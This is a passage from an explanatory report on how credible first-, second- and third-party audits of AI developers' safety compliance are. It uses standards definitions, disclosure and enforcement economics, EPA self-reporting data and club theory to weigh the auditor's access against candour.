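# How credible are first-party, second-party and third-party audits of AI safety compliance?

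## What are first-party, second-party and third-party audits, and what makes one credible?

An audit of AI safety compliance checks whether a company that develops AI follows the safety rules that apply to it. Those rules may come from laws, technical standards, or the company's own published promises. People usually classify audits by who does the checking. In a first-party audit, the company checks itself. In a second-party audit, the auditor has its own stake in the company, such as a customer or insurer. In a third-party audit, the auditor belongs to neither the company nor those who deal with it.

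First-party audits, which are self-checks, are usually ranked as the least credible and third-party audits, which are outside checks, as the most, with second-party audits in between. This ranking developed in ordinary industries and may not apply to frontier AI developers, the companies that build models at or near the highest level of capability. Much of what an auditor would want to see at those companies is confidential.

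### How standards bodies draw the lines

An audit of a brake manufacturer is first-party when the manufacturer's own quality team inspects the production line with a checklist. It is second-party when a carmaker that buys the brakes sends engineers to inspect the same line. According to *1st, 2nd & 3rd Party Audits Explained*, a guide from the American National Standards Institute, supplier audits like this are the most common second-party audits. The audit is third-party when a certification body visits the plant, compares it with ISO 9001 (an international standard for quality management) and grants or refuses a certificate.

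ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary for testing, inspection and certification maintained by two international standards organisations, formally defines the three parties. A first party is whoever provides the thing being assessed, or is itself being assessed. A second party has a "user interest" in that thing. A third party has no user interest and is independent of the provider, meaning free from its control or authority.

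Two notes to these definitions are important for AI. Under the first, an outside consultant who works on a company's behalf and under its control is still doing a first-party audit, so bringing in outsiders does not by itself move a check up the ranking. Under the second, first, second and third party do not mean the parties to a contract. A certification body can contract with and take payment from the firm it audits and still be a third party, so long as the firm does not control it.

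Standards differ on which category some auditors belong to. The ISO/IEC vocabulary counts regulators that protect consumers as second parties because they represent users, but ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) classes statutory and regulatory audits as third-party, along with certification. The two documents also define second parties differently. The vocabulary requires a user interest, while the definition of an audit in ISO (2026) refers to parties with an interest in the organisation, "such as customers". That could include an insurer or a trade association, even though neither uses the product. Below, insurers and trade associations count as second parties, and regulators count as third parties.

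### Audit, evaluation, certification, accreditation

People discussing AI often confuse four terms, which an example can help distinguish. Suppose a developer has a safety framework, a published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches set thresholds. The framework promises that before each release, the company will test whether the new model helps people make biological weapons.

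Running that test is an evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. An audit checks whether the company tested the version it released, at the time and in the way it promised, and whether it then acted on the result. The paper defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines records, technologies and claims, in order to assure others that the information is accurate or that the company meets the standard. An audit may include evaluations, but someone must compare a test score with a rule before it can show anything about compliance.

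Certification is a formal statement, which may follow an audit, that a firm or product meets a set standard. Accreditation is a higher body's approval of the auditor. ISO/IEC reserve "certification" for statements by third parties, call a company's own statement a "declaration", and have no word for a second party's statement. Writers on AI are less strict. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "self-certification" where the applicant is also the certifier, and notes the conflict of interest this creates.

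The term "audit" is used most loosely. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) criticises the use of the word for many different kinds of evaluation and proposes reserving it for checks in which the auditor has formal access to the system and reaches a definite outcome, such as pass or fail. ISO's definition is less strict, because the auditor only has to judge how far an organisation meets the criteria. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen (2025) sorted what were probably hundreds of assessment efforts and found that the same few labels covered everything from open-ended probing to checking a single number. Bogen's example of a narrow audit comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which requires independent audits of automated hiring tools on a specific measure of bias. Such audits help in comparing organisations but are poor at finding forms of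 discrimination that nobody thought to measure. Bogen worries that loose terms let lawmakers pass requirements that look rigorous but achieve little.

### Why "third-party" means two things

The literature on AI auditing uses these terms differently from the standards. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), a survey of the field, classifies audits by the auditor's contractual relationship to the target. Internal teams do first-party audits, contractors do second-party audits, and only people with no contract with the target do third-party audits. Its model of a third-party auditor is ProPublica, an investigative newsroom that analysed a risk score used in criminal justice and showed that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely to reoffend more often than it did white defendants.

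Others have taken up the scheme. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, lists PwC and Deloitte among second-party auditors, and *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on AI audits in the European Union, does the same with the "big four" accounting firms. The two vocabularies then give different answers for some of the commonest arrangements:

| Who does the checking | Standards usage | Common AI usage |
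|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff | First-party | First-party |
| A consultant working under the company's control | First-party | Second-party |
| A customer checking its supplier | Second-party | No clear place |
| A certifier that the company hires but does not control | Third-party | Second-party |
| A journalist or academic with no contract | Usually third-party | Third-party |

The difference has already caused one public dispute. Pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, hired academic researchers to audit its software. They examined the code, tested it on deliberately biased data, and published their methods and results in full. When the company marketed this as a peer-reviewed "third-party audit", many members of the research community objected in an open letter, because pymetrics had paid for the study and several of its employees were co-authors. The standards usage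 would allow the payment, though the employees' part in the work would be awkward under that usage too.

The AI usage has some merit, because a contract gives the audited company leverage over its auditor, and readers need to know when one exists. But it groups a consultant who takes instructions from management with an accredited certifier that can refuse a certificate, and it has no obvious place for customers and insurers. It also fits badly with the evidence from older industries, where the audited firm has very often hired the "third-party" auditor.

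The rest of this report therefore uses "third-party" as standards bodies define it, and "auditee-pays" for an arrangement in which the audited firm chooses and pays its auditor. Many third-party auditors work under this arrangement, which gives them a reason to go easy on the client.

### Why outsiders need someone to look

Audits are useful when the seller knows something about a product that the buyer cannot find out. Economists use the term "credence attribute" for a quality that buyers cannot check even after using the product. Food is the standard example. In *The Reliability of Certification*, Jahn, Schramm and Spiller (2005) point to organic farming, animal welfare and fair trade, which all describe how food is produced. Consumers cannot taste any of these, so mislabelling is a constant risk.

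Cihon and colleagues split these hidden qualities into two kinds when they apply the idea to AI. They reserve "credence attributes" for those that outsiders can detect only as trends over many observations or at great cost, such as whether a system treats groups of people fairly or holds up against rare threats. A single user who asks a chatbot a dozen questions learns almost nothing about either, but an organisation that asks a hundred thousand and keeps records may learn quite a lot.

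"Potemkin attributes", named after the fake villages of Russian legend, are qualities that outsiders cannot detect without inside information. The finished product may look the same whether or not it has them. Cihon and colleagues give the examples of whether a company followed its ethical principles when it developed a system, how secure the system is, and how thoroughly the company tested it.

The two kinds of quality call for different auditors. A patient outsider with access to the public product can investigate a credence attribute, but for a Potemkin attribute somebody has to open the company's files or talk to its staff. Compliance with safety rules is mostly a Potemkin attribute. Rules about when to test, who must approve a release and how to guard a model against theft concern conduct inside the company, and querying the released model won't reveal whether anyone followed them.

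Brundage and colleagues think it is not enough for companies to publish details of their safety work, because some details are confidential for good reason (a full account of a safeguard can help people break it) and others take an expert to interpret. Without a trusted check, they argue, careful developers pay for safety work while careless ones make the same claims after spending less. An audit lets outsiders rely on someone else's examination of material they will never see themselves, but it only helps if they have grounds to believe what the auditor tells them.

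### A measure of credibility

Accounting researchers faced this problem long before AI. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, lists Linda DeAngelo's 1981 definition of audit quality as one of the two most cited. She defined it as the joint probability that the auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. An audit can therefore fail because the auditor misses a breach or because the auditor finds one and doesn't report it.

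A little probability turns this into a measure of how much a clean report should reassure an outsider. Three numbers go in:

- *p* is the chance that the firm complies, as the outsider judges it before reading any report;
- *a* is the chance that the auditor sees a breach if there is one;
- *r* is the chance that the auditor reports a breach after seeing it.

Assume that there are no false alarms, so a firm that complies always gets a clean report. A firm in breach gets a bad report only if the auditor both sees the breach and reports it, which happens with probability *a* × *r*. The rest of the time, with probability 1 − *ar*, it gets a clean report that it does not deserve. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a firm with a clean report really complies is

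*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *ar*)).

Suppose there are 1,000 firms and *p* is 0.7, so 700 comply and 300 do not. Suppose first that all of them audit themselves. Their own staff see nearly everything (*a* = 0.9) but seldom tell the public about a breach (*r* = 0.2). The product *ar* is 0.18, so 54 of the 300 offenders get a bad report and 246 get a clean one. That makes 946 clean reports, of which 700 are true, so an outsider who reads one should put the chance of compliance at 0.74, barely above the initial 0.70.

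A well-placed outside auditor sees somewhat less (*a* = 0.7) but reports most of what it finds (*r* = 0.8), so the product rises to 0.56. Of the 300 offenders, 168 now get a bad report and 132 get a clean one. The probability that a clean report is correct is 700/832, or 0.84.

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured *a* and *r* for AI audits in this form, so the shape of the formula is more informative than the particular values. Because *a* and *r* enter only as a product, the lower of the two limits the result. If the self-auditing firms had perfect sight of their own affairs, with *a* at 1, the result to two decimals would still be 0.74. Doubling their candour *r* from 0.2 to 0.4 instead would raise it to 0.78. For an outsider who starts at 0.7 to become 95 per cent sure, *ar* must reach about 0.88, so neither number can be lower than that. The result also depends on the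 starting point. If outsiders already distrust a firm, with *p* at 0.3, a clean report from the same well-placed auditor raises the chance of compliance to only about 0.49.

The formula ignores false alarms, which do happen and would somewhat lower the value of a clean report. It also treats detecting a breach and reporting it as independent, though an auditor who would rather not report a breach may also not look very hard for one. Finally, according to Cihon and colleagues, certification can fail either because a firm does not meet the standard or because the standard does not achieve what its designers wanted. The formula covers only the first kind of failure, so a perfect audit against a weak standard would score close to 1 even if the standard protected nobody.

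Who receives the report also matters. A company may share all of a self-audit's findings with its board and none with the public, in which case *r* is high for the board and near zero for everyone else. Costanza-Chock and colleagues found that companies do not typically disclose the results of internal AI audits, and that outsiders can see little of whether anyone acts on the recommendations. Companies can also restrict access to outside audits. HireVue, another hiring-software company, commissioned an audit from an outside firm and then drew criticism for misrepresenting the results and putting the report behind a non-disclosure agreement.

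Seen this way, the usual ranking of first, second and third party is a claim about *r*: the less an auditor has to lose from bad news, the more likely the bad news is to come out. The ranking doesn't cover *a*, which in AI often seems to be lower for more independent auditors. Company statements draw on inside access but lack credibility, as Brundage and colleagues put it, while third parties may be free of conflicts of interest but often see too little to assess the risk. Bogen describes the same tradeoff, noting that auditors with no ties to a company can speak freely but may lack the technical detail to check what it tells them. If third parties have too little access, the ranking can reverse.

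## When can a company's report on itself be believed?

First-party audits tend to have a high *a*, the chance of seeing a breach, but a low *r*, the chance of reporting one. The credibility of a self-report therefore depends on whether anything leads the firm to disclose the breaches it finds. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, and some of their results give more reason to trust self-reports than one might expect.

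### Cheap talk and costly signals

Suppose outsiders think that 700 of 1,000 firms test their products properly. Any firm can put "we test everything before release" on its website, and a careless firm can do so as easily as a careful one. If the claim won customers, all 300 careless firms would publish it too, so a reader who saw it should still put the chance of proper testing at 0.70. Economists call statements like this cheap talk.

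Cheap talk can carry some information if the speaker and the listener want similar things. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the speaker can reveal everything and the listener can believe it if their interests match, but the talk carries no information if one side's gain is always the other's loss. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the cases in between, where the speaker divides the range of possible truths into blocks and reveals only which block the truth lies in.

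An example with invented numbers shows why. The risk at a chemical plant lies somewhere between 0 and 100, and the regulator thinks every value equally likely. The regulator wants restrictions that match the risk, such as restrictions of strength 40 for a risk of 40. The company also fears accidents, but it would bear only part of the damage, so it wants restrictions 10 points milder. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the restrictions it wants and those imposed.

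If the regulator took exact figures at face value, a company with a risk of 40 would report 30, so the regulator can't rely on exact figures. It can still believe two vague messages. The company reports "low" for any risk under 70, and the regulator responds with 35, the middle of that range. The company reports "high" for any risk above 70, and the regulator responds with 85. A company at exactly 70 wants restrictions of 60, which is as far from 35 as from 85. Above 70, it prefers the stricter response because the milder one would leave its plant more dangerous than even the company wants. When the company wants restrictions 10 points looser than the regulator does, no finer report is credible, and once that gap reaches 25, even two vague messages stop being credible. So a company that publishes only broad ratings of its own safety may be telling outsiders about as much as they could believe.

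A company can make its report more believable by taking on a burden that a worse company would not accept. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes the classic example, Michael Spence's 1973 work, in which talented workers use higher education to signal their talent to employers. The signal works if talented workers find education easier than others do. If it were equally hard for everyone, everyone with something to gain would get it, and employers could not use it to identify talent.

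For a company, the equivalent might be a promise to forfeit $100 million if a serious breach comes to light within five years. Suppose the chance of that is 2 per cent for a careful firm and 40 per cent for a careless one, and that a reputation for care is worth $10 million to either. The promise costs the careful firm $2 million on average and the careless firm $40 million, so only the careful firm makes it. Any sum between $25 million and $500 million would deter only the careless firm. A $1 million safety brochure would not distinguish the two, because both would pay for it. The label of a voluntary industry programme has the same weakness if members who ignore the rules can get it as easily as members who keep them.

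The promise to forfeit money also depends on someone outside the firm finding the breach. If nobody outside ever looks, the firm will never have to forfeit the money, and the promise no longer makes its report more credible.

### Why silence can amount to a confession

Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum of models. At one end, speakers can lie freely, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. At the other end, speakers can keep quiet but cannot lie, as in the models that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published in 1981. Grossman's and Milgrom's models give the best reason to trust what companies publish about themselves.

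Milgrom's example is a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. The salesman can report or conceal each one but cannot misreport any, perhaps because the buyer can try the product or because the law punishes false advertising. Vague statements are allowed if they are true. Milgrom showed that if communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer should assume the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

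The argument is known as unravelling. In an example with three firms, Alder carries out 90 per cent of the safety checks that its industry expects, Birch 60 per cent and Cedar 30 per cent. Outsiders know the three scores but not which firm has which. They treat a silent firm as having the average score of all the silent firms.

If all three stay silent, outsiders treat each as a 60, so Alder publishes its 90. The average of the remaining two is then 45, so Birch gains by publishing its 60. Outsiders can now work out that Cedar's score is 30 whether it publishes or not. Cedar could truthfully announce that it carries out "at least 20 per cent" of the checks, but a sceptical reader would wonder why it had not picked a higher number. Each firm publishes to avoid being mistaken for the firms below it, so this works even if none of them is honest by temperament.

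The unravelling argument holds only if outsiders can verify the disclosures. If they can't check the scores, Cedar can claim a 90 as easily as Alder can. All three firms then claim 90, outsiders ignore the claims and treat every firm as a 60, and Cedar is rated 30 points above its true score. Unravelling therefore still requires an auditor, but the auditor has less to do because it only has to confirm figures that firms have chosen to publish.

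Outsiders must also know whether a firm has results it isn't publishing. Suppose there are two firms at each score of 90, 60 and 30, and one of each pair has never counted its checks, so it has no score to publish and can't prove that it has none. The firms that counted 90 and 60 publish. The firm that counted 30 stays silent, and outsiders can't tell it apart from the three that never counted. The four silent firms average 52.5, so outsiders rate the firm that counted 30 22.5 points higher than if it had published. Outsiders have the same problem with AI developers if they don't know which tests a company has run.

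Finally, disclosure must do little harm to the firm making it. Suppose publishing lowers the payoff of each of the three original firms by 20 points, perhaps because the details help competitors. Alder still publishes, since a net 70 beats the 60 it would get if everyone stayed silent. Birch would net only 40 by publishing and gets 45 by staying silent with Cedar, so the unravelling can stop there. Birch, a mediocre firm, has a respectable reason for secrecy, and Cedar benefits from being grouped with it.

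### What happens when reporting is compulsory

Governments can address firms' silence by requiring them to report and specifying in advance what the report must contain. Under the US Toxics Release Inventory, which began in 1987, plants report their own releases of listed chemicals and the government publishes the figures. A plant that omits a required figure is breaking the law, so it can't defend the omission as a matter of discretion.

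The reports still need to be verified, and their record on accuracy is poor. *Improving Audit Mechanisms for Environmental Information Disclosure Programs* (Oestreich, 2012) reviews several studies of the inventory. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) found that some US chemical plants often estimated their air emissions inaccurately. Wolf (1996) found that up to a third of facilities broke the reporting requirements in a given year. Williams and colleagues (2002) found that the semiconductor industry reported significantly lower figures to the inventory than to other national databases of toxic releases.

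The programme's best-known success is a fall of more than 45 per cent in emissions of the listed chemicals over the first two decades (Koehler and Spengler 2007). If plants supplied the figures and some of them under-reported, part of that fall, though not necessarily a large part, could be a change in reporting. A firm that published high figures was more likely to see an abnormal drop in its share price, which gave it a reason both to cut pollution and to understate its emissions in the next report.

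Publishing figures does not guarantee that the right audience reads them, either. Bui and Mayer (2003) found no significant broad response from local communities to the inventory's data, and questioned how well the public can process complex information about hazardous emissions. Antweiler and Harrison (2003) found that, under Canada's similar programme, companies facing consumer pressure cut easily visible releases, such as those into the air, and increased less visible ones, such as those underground. A reader who checked only the air figures would have thought these companies were improving.

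### Self-reporting backed by fines

Oestreich's explanation for under-reporting is that firms expect to lose less in fines than they would by reporting truthfully. Ontario's environment ministry was responsible for at least 125,000 facilities and could inspect about 5,000 a year, so each had about a 4 per cent chance of a visit. Suppose that a firm would lose $10,000 in the market by reporting its emissions truthfully, and that the fine for under-reporting is $100,000. Under-reporting would then cost the firm $4,000 on average, which is less than the $10,000 it would lose by being honest. The fine would have to exceed $250,000 to make honesty the cheaper choice at that rate of inspection. A government could instead inspect more often or, as several economists have proposed, put firms that it catches into a group that faces tougher sanctions until they comply.

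Fines can also reward confession. In Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, a firm that has broken a rule can admit it and pay a reduced fine *R*, or keep quiet and face the full fine *F* with probability *q*. If it cares only about average cost, it confesses when

*R* ≤ *qF*.

If a firm has a 10 per cent chance of being caught and the full fine is $1 million, staying silent costs it $100,000 on average. The firm is therefore no worse off if it reports itself and pays $100,000, and slightly better off if it pays $99,000. A firm that dislikes risk would pay a little more than $100,000 to avoid the chance of the full fine. The discount doesn't make breaking the rule more attractive, because a firm deciding whether to break it expects to pay about $100,000 either way.

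Self-reporting also saves the regulator work. If 300 of 1,000 firms have broken the rule, a 10 per cent inspection rate means 100 inspections. Once the 300 have confessed, the regulator needs to inspect only 70 of the other 700 to keep the same 10 per cent chance of inspection for each.

In the ideal version of the scheme, every guilty firm confesses, and innocent firms don't because confessing costs money. Outsiders can therefore believe a firm that reports no violations. Inspectors visit only innocent firms, so if their tests sometimes go wrong, every firm they fine is innocent too. An agency would be tempted to stop inspecting because it never finds a real offender, but guilty firms would soon stop confessing if inspections ended.

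Kaplow and Shavell suggest several reasons why real firms fall short of this ideal. The discount for confessing may be too small. Some firms underestimate the penalty or their chance of getting caught, and some don't know they have broken a rule, for instance because they don't realise that a chemical they use is a regulated toxic substance. Others know that their violation is unusually hard to find. If the average chance of detection is 10 per cent but a particular firm's is 2 per cent, silence costs that firm $20,000 on average, so it won't pay $100,000 to confess. The scheme therefore works least well for violations that are hardest for outsiders to find.

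### Why a firm might prefer not to look

Kaplow and Shavell assume that a firm knows what it has done, but in complicated industries it has to find out first. Occidental Petroleum had to monitor 140,000 points for possible leaks at four Texas facilities, which produced between 4 and 7 million pieces of data. Discovering a problem can also make a firm's position worse. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) reports that Coors paid for an environmental review of its Colorado brewery and found that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. When Coors disclosed this, the state sought more than $1 million in fines, although the agency would never have known about the violation without the company's own investigation.

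An internal audit leaves documents that a court can demand and employees who might talk, so it raises the chance that the regulator will learn of any problem the firm leaves unfixed. In Pfaff and Sanchirico's example, this chance is 30 per cent if the firm has audited itself and 15 per cent if it has not.

If the leak in that example does $1 million of harm, the regulator wants a firm that knows about it to face an expected fine of $1 million, so that the firm will pay for any repair that costs less than that. With a 30 per cent chance of detection, the fine has to be about $3.3 million. A firm that has never looked for leaks has only a 15 per cent chance of facing that fine, so it expects to pay $500,000.

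Now suppose that an audit costs $50,000 and the repair costs $600,000. Society would gain $350,000 if the firm did both, but a firm that suspects a leak would spend $650,000 to avoid an expected fine of $500,000, so it does better not to audit. The fine is large enough to make a firm that knows about a leak repair it, but firms still have a reason not to find out.

This means that *a*, in the measure of credibility, isn't fixed for a first-party audit. A firm whose staff could see nearly everything may arrange for them not to, and then truthfully report that it knows of no violations.

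Pfaff and Sanchirico's basic remedy is to fine firms more if they haven't investigated themselves, so that investigating no longer raises the expected fine. Regulators can rarely observe how hard a firm has looked, but they do know how they found the violation, so they can charge less when the evidence suggests that the firm had been checking. In the example, 70 per cent of the investigating firms that get caught are caught with a revealing document, against 20 per cent of the others. If the regulator charges one and a third times the harm when it has such a document and eight times the harm when it doesn't, the expected fine equals the harm for both kinds of firm.

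American states made simpler concessions. By 2000, 21 of them had passed some form of "audit privilege", which keeps self-audits out of court, and some also offered immunity from penalties. Guerrero and Innes compared industries across states from 1989 to 2003 and found that privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, which they attribute to more self-auditing. Sweeping immunity raised pollution because firms had less reason to prevent violations.

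### What firms confessed to

Since 1995, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced fines for firms that report their own violations. Its Audit Policy waives the whole punitive part of a fine if a firm finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly, fixes it within 60 days and takes steps to stop it happening again. The agency still charges the firm for whatever it gained by breaking the rule, and the policy excludes repeated violations and those that may cause serious harm.

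The agency proudly announced that by October 1999 about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) coded about 3,400 self-disclosed violations from 137 cases between 1994 and 1999 and compared them with violations the agency had found through ordinary enforcement.

| | Self-disclosed | Ordinary enforcement (administrative cases) |
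|---|---|---|
| Share that concerned reporting or record-keeping | 91.5% | 17.7% |
| Average fine per violation, before any discount for disclosure | $5,674 | $17,800 |

Firms mostly reported paperwork violations. In one batch of 600 violations that the agency publicised, 511 came from a single telephone company, GTE, which had failed to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. Few firms reported major emissions, which are the main focus of ordinary enforcement.

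Pfaff and Sanchirico consider several explanations. Firms might confess to small violations to distract the EPA from large ones, though conversations with agency staff about this were inconclusive. Missing paperwork may also be cheaper to find than a leak. The discount also favours paperwork violations, because it covers only the punitive part of the fine. Confessing therefore pays when the punitive share of the fine is larger than the chance of escaping detection. If the chance of detection is 10 per cent, that share has to exceed 90 per cent. For GTE it was 98 per cent, since the company had saved only $52,264 by not filing the notices and the agency waived $2.38 million. A factory that has put off buying expensive pollution controls has saved far more, so it would still owe a large sum after confessing, and private plaintiffs might also sue it over the emissions.

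The data can't show which explanation is right. They also leave out any firms that found serious problems and fixed them without telling anyone, which would count as a success for self-auditing. But under any of the explanations, the pattern is discouraging evidence about public self-reports, because an outsider who relied on these firms' disclosures, which were largely about paperwork, would have learned very little about pollution.

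Firms that disclose under such policies also promise to police themselves in future. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied whether firms keep such promises in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), using US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a poor record of compliance, which outsiders had most reason to worry about, were significantly less likely to follow through. Firms chose whether to make the promise, so the study can't rule out that those that did differed from the rest in other ways. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could not replace ordinary enforcement.

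### Admissions and clean reports

People tend to trust statements against the speaker's interest, and they are usually right to believe the admission itself. A firm that has done nothing wrong gains little by inventing a violation and paying a fine for it. Pfaff and Sanchirico raise one exception, in which a firm invents a moderate problem to distract the regulator from a serious one that it suspects but hasn't investigated.

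The more common mistake is to treat an admission as proof of candour about everything else. GTE's disclosure saved the company $2.38 million, so it was less of a statement against interest than it looks. Before giving a firm credit for an admission, a reader should ask what would have happened if the firm had stayed silent. If the news was about to come out anyway, or if confessing saved the firm money, the admission was in the firm's interest, and a reader can infer little from it about what else the firm might be hiding.

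Kaplow and Shavell's scheme handles this by only slightly lowering a firm's chance of inspection when it confesses to a minor violation. Suppose that firms pay a reduced fine of $100,000 for confessing to the worst violation and $20,000 for confessing to a minor one, and that the maximum penalty is $1 million. The regulator inspects 10 per cent of the firms that report nothing, about 8.2 per cent of those that confess to the minor violation, and none of those that confess to the worst. A firm that hides the worst violation by confessing only to the minor one pays $20,000 and risks having to pay another $980,000 if inspected. Its average total is $100,000, the same as if it had confessed to the worst violation.

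A company's report that it found no violations needs more support than an admission of one, because a guilty company would also want to publish a clean report. A clean report deserves belief if its contents were fixed in advance, so that readers can spot omissions, and if the company had no reason to avoid looking for problems. Outsiders must also be able to check it, often enough and with a large enough penalty that the company would expect to lose by lying. This condition gets harder to meet as the stakes rise. If a false clean report is worth $10 million to a company and outsiders catch one lie in twenty, the penalty has to exceed $200 million. Where no such penalty exists, the remaining option is to catch more lies by sending in someone other than the company to look.

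## Why does club theory tie the value of a label to monitoring?

A firm can hire someone to check its claims, but its customers then have to learn what it promised, who checked and how. Many firms instead join a voluntary programme that gives every member the same rules and label. By 2010, about 250,000 facilities in 155 countries had joined ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Political scientists and economists study such programmes using club theory, which explains why a label tends to lose its value when nobody monitors the firms that use it.

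### From golf courses to green clubs

Club goods are excludable, meaning their supplier can keep people from using them, and non-rival, meaning one person's use leaves as much for everyone else. Golf courses, toll bridges and cinemas are examples, though they become rival when crowded. Most writers trace the theory of clubs to James Buchanan's *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965). People join Buchanan's clubs to share the good, and their fees pay for it.

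*Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) adapts the idea to voluntary environmental programmes. Members of a "green club" provide a public benefit, such as cleaner air, beyond what the law requires. In return, they can use the club's name, and regulators, customers and neighbours may think better of them. This shared reputation is the club good, because only members can use it and one member's use doesn't prevent another's.

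The main expense of membership is following the rules. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash cite an estimate that a facility initially spends between $25,000 and more than $100,000 on an ISO 14001 management system and its audit.

A firm could do the same work without joining a club, but outsiders might dismiss its claims as empty, and it could quietly drop its promises later. A club's rules are harder to change than one firm's policy, and its label becomes better known as more firms use it.

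The reward still depends on whether an audience notices the label. Potoski and Prakash interviewed three managers of certified plants, and only one thought certification sent a signal to consumers. All nine state and federal regulators they spoke to recognised it as a sign of some commitment. Audiences may also punish firms that stay out but not reward those that join, so membership can become just another business expense.

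### Standards and swords

A club's founders must decide what to require of members and how to enforce it. Potoski and Prakash call the requirements "club standards" and the enforcement methods "swords", a term that recalls Thomas Hobbes's remark that covenants without the sword are but words. Their three swords are external auditing, public disclosure and sanctions.

Of the three swords, auditing raises *a*, the chance that someone sees a breach. Disclosure raises *r*, the chance that outsiders hear about it. Sanctions determine the consequences for the member. An audit with neither disclosure nor sanctions may amount to privately advising the firm to improve.

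*Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) describes ISO 14001 as a weak-sword programme, meaning that its monitoring and sanctions are weak. Certified facilities need a new audit every year, but the programme doesn't seem to have a way to punish members that break the rules. It also asks them to commit to obeying environmental law without requiring them to show that their record has improved. A strong-sword programme would have audits, disclosure and sanctions, while a medium-sword programme would have audits and disclosure but no sanctions.

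Charities also have clubs, and these face the same problem. Prakash and Gugerty (2010) say in *Trust but Verify?* that some of these programmes could be designed to obscure information rather than reveal it, and call them "charity washes". *Regulation by Reputation* (Gugerty, Tremblay-Boire and Prakash, 2016) compared 224 clubs for nonprofit organisations. Strict monitoring and sanctions were more likely in clubs that focused on fundraising, in clubs that issued certificates rather than just a code of conduct, and in older clubs. The fundraising result fits the theory, since donors can withhold money.

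### When keeping the rules pays

Using a club's label without keeping its rules is known as shirking. Suppose that a label is worth $10 million to a member and that keeping the rules costs $4 million. An honest member gains $6 million. A shirker saves the $4 million but loses the label if someone exposes it, which happens with probability *d*. Its expected gain is therefore $10 million × (1 − *d*), and the member keeps the rules only if

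6 ≥ 10(1 − *d*), or *d* ≥ 0.4.

In general, a firm has reason to comply only if *d*, the chance of exposure, is at least the cost of compliance divided by the value of the label. If the label is worth $10 million, a chance of 20 per cent is enough for a firm that could comply for $2 million, but a firm that would have to spend $7 million needs 70 per cent. The firms furthest from meeting the standard therefore need the most monitoring.

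The chance of exposure *d* is the product *ar* from the measure of credibility. In the earlier example, it was 0.18 for firms that audited themselves and 0.56 for firms with a well-placed outside auditor. With these costs, every member would shirk under self-audit and comply under the outside auditor. The earlier example fixed the share of compliant firms at 70 per cent, but here the share depends on the audit. A good audit makes a clean report more believable partly by giving firms a reason to comply.

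The label's value also depends on how much shirking the audience expects. Suppose customers would pay $10 million for the label of a firm they knew to be honest and nothing for a shirker's, but can't tell the two apart. They then discount every member's label by the share of members they expect to shirk.

| Share of members expected to shirk | Value of the label | Chance of exposure needed for compliance |
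|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | 0.40 |
| 20% | $8 million | 0.50 |
| 40% | $6 million | 0.67 |
| 60% | $4 million | 1.00 |

If a club exposes 45 per cent of shirkers, its members comply as long as customers trust them completely, because complying earns them $6 million and shirking would earn them an expected $5.5 million. But if a rumour leads customers to expect a fifth of the members to shirk, the label's value falls to $8 million. Complying now earns $4 million and shirking $4.4 million, so members start to shirk, and more of them do so than customers expected. If the club exposed 60 per cent of shirkers, its members would keep complying despite the rumour, and would start to shirk only if customers expected more than a third of them to do so.

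Honest members have a reason to want monitoring, even though they pay for it, because they suffer when another member misbehaves. Gugerty and colleagues describe a "contamination problem" among nonprofits, where a scandal at one organisation damages the reputation of others because donors can't see which of them are well run. However, contamination also gives a club a reason to deal with offenders quietly.

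The calculation so far treats membership as a single decision, but most firms expect to go on using a label for years. van 't Veld and Kotchen (2010), in *Green Clubs*, an economics paper that shares its title with Potoski and Prakash's review, take this into account. In their model, the club catches a cheating member with probability *q* each period and expels it forever. A member stays honest if

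yearly profit from honest membership ≥ ((1 − δ)(1 − *q*) / *q*) × yearly cost of compliance,

where δ is the weight that the firm gives to next year's profit relative to this year's. If the firm ignores the future, δ is 0 and the example again gives a threshold of 0.4. If δ is 0.9, the threshold falls to about 0.06, because a cheat now risks many years of profit to save one year's costs.

A patient firm with a valuable label may therefore need only light monitoring. This result depends on expulsion being permanent and on the decision-maker caring about the future. A company close to bankruptcy, or a manager about to leave, would need closer monitoring. Expulsion may also be the heaviest penalty a voluntary club can impose, since a member facing a large fine can leave.

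### Who should do the monitoring?

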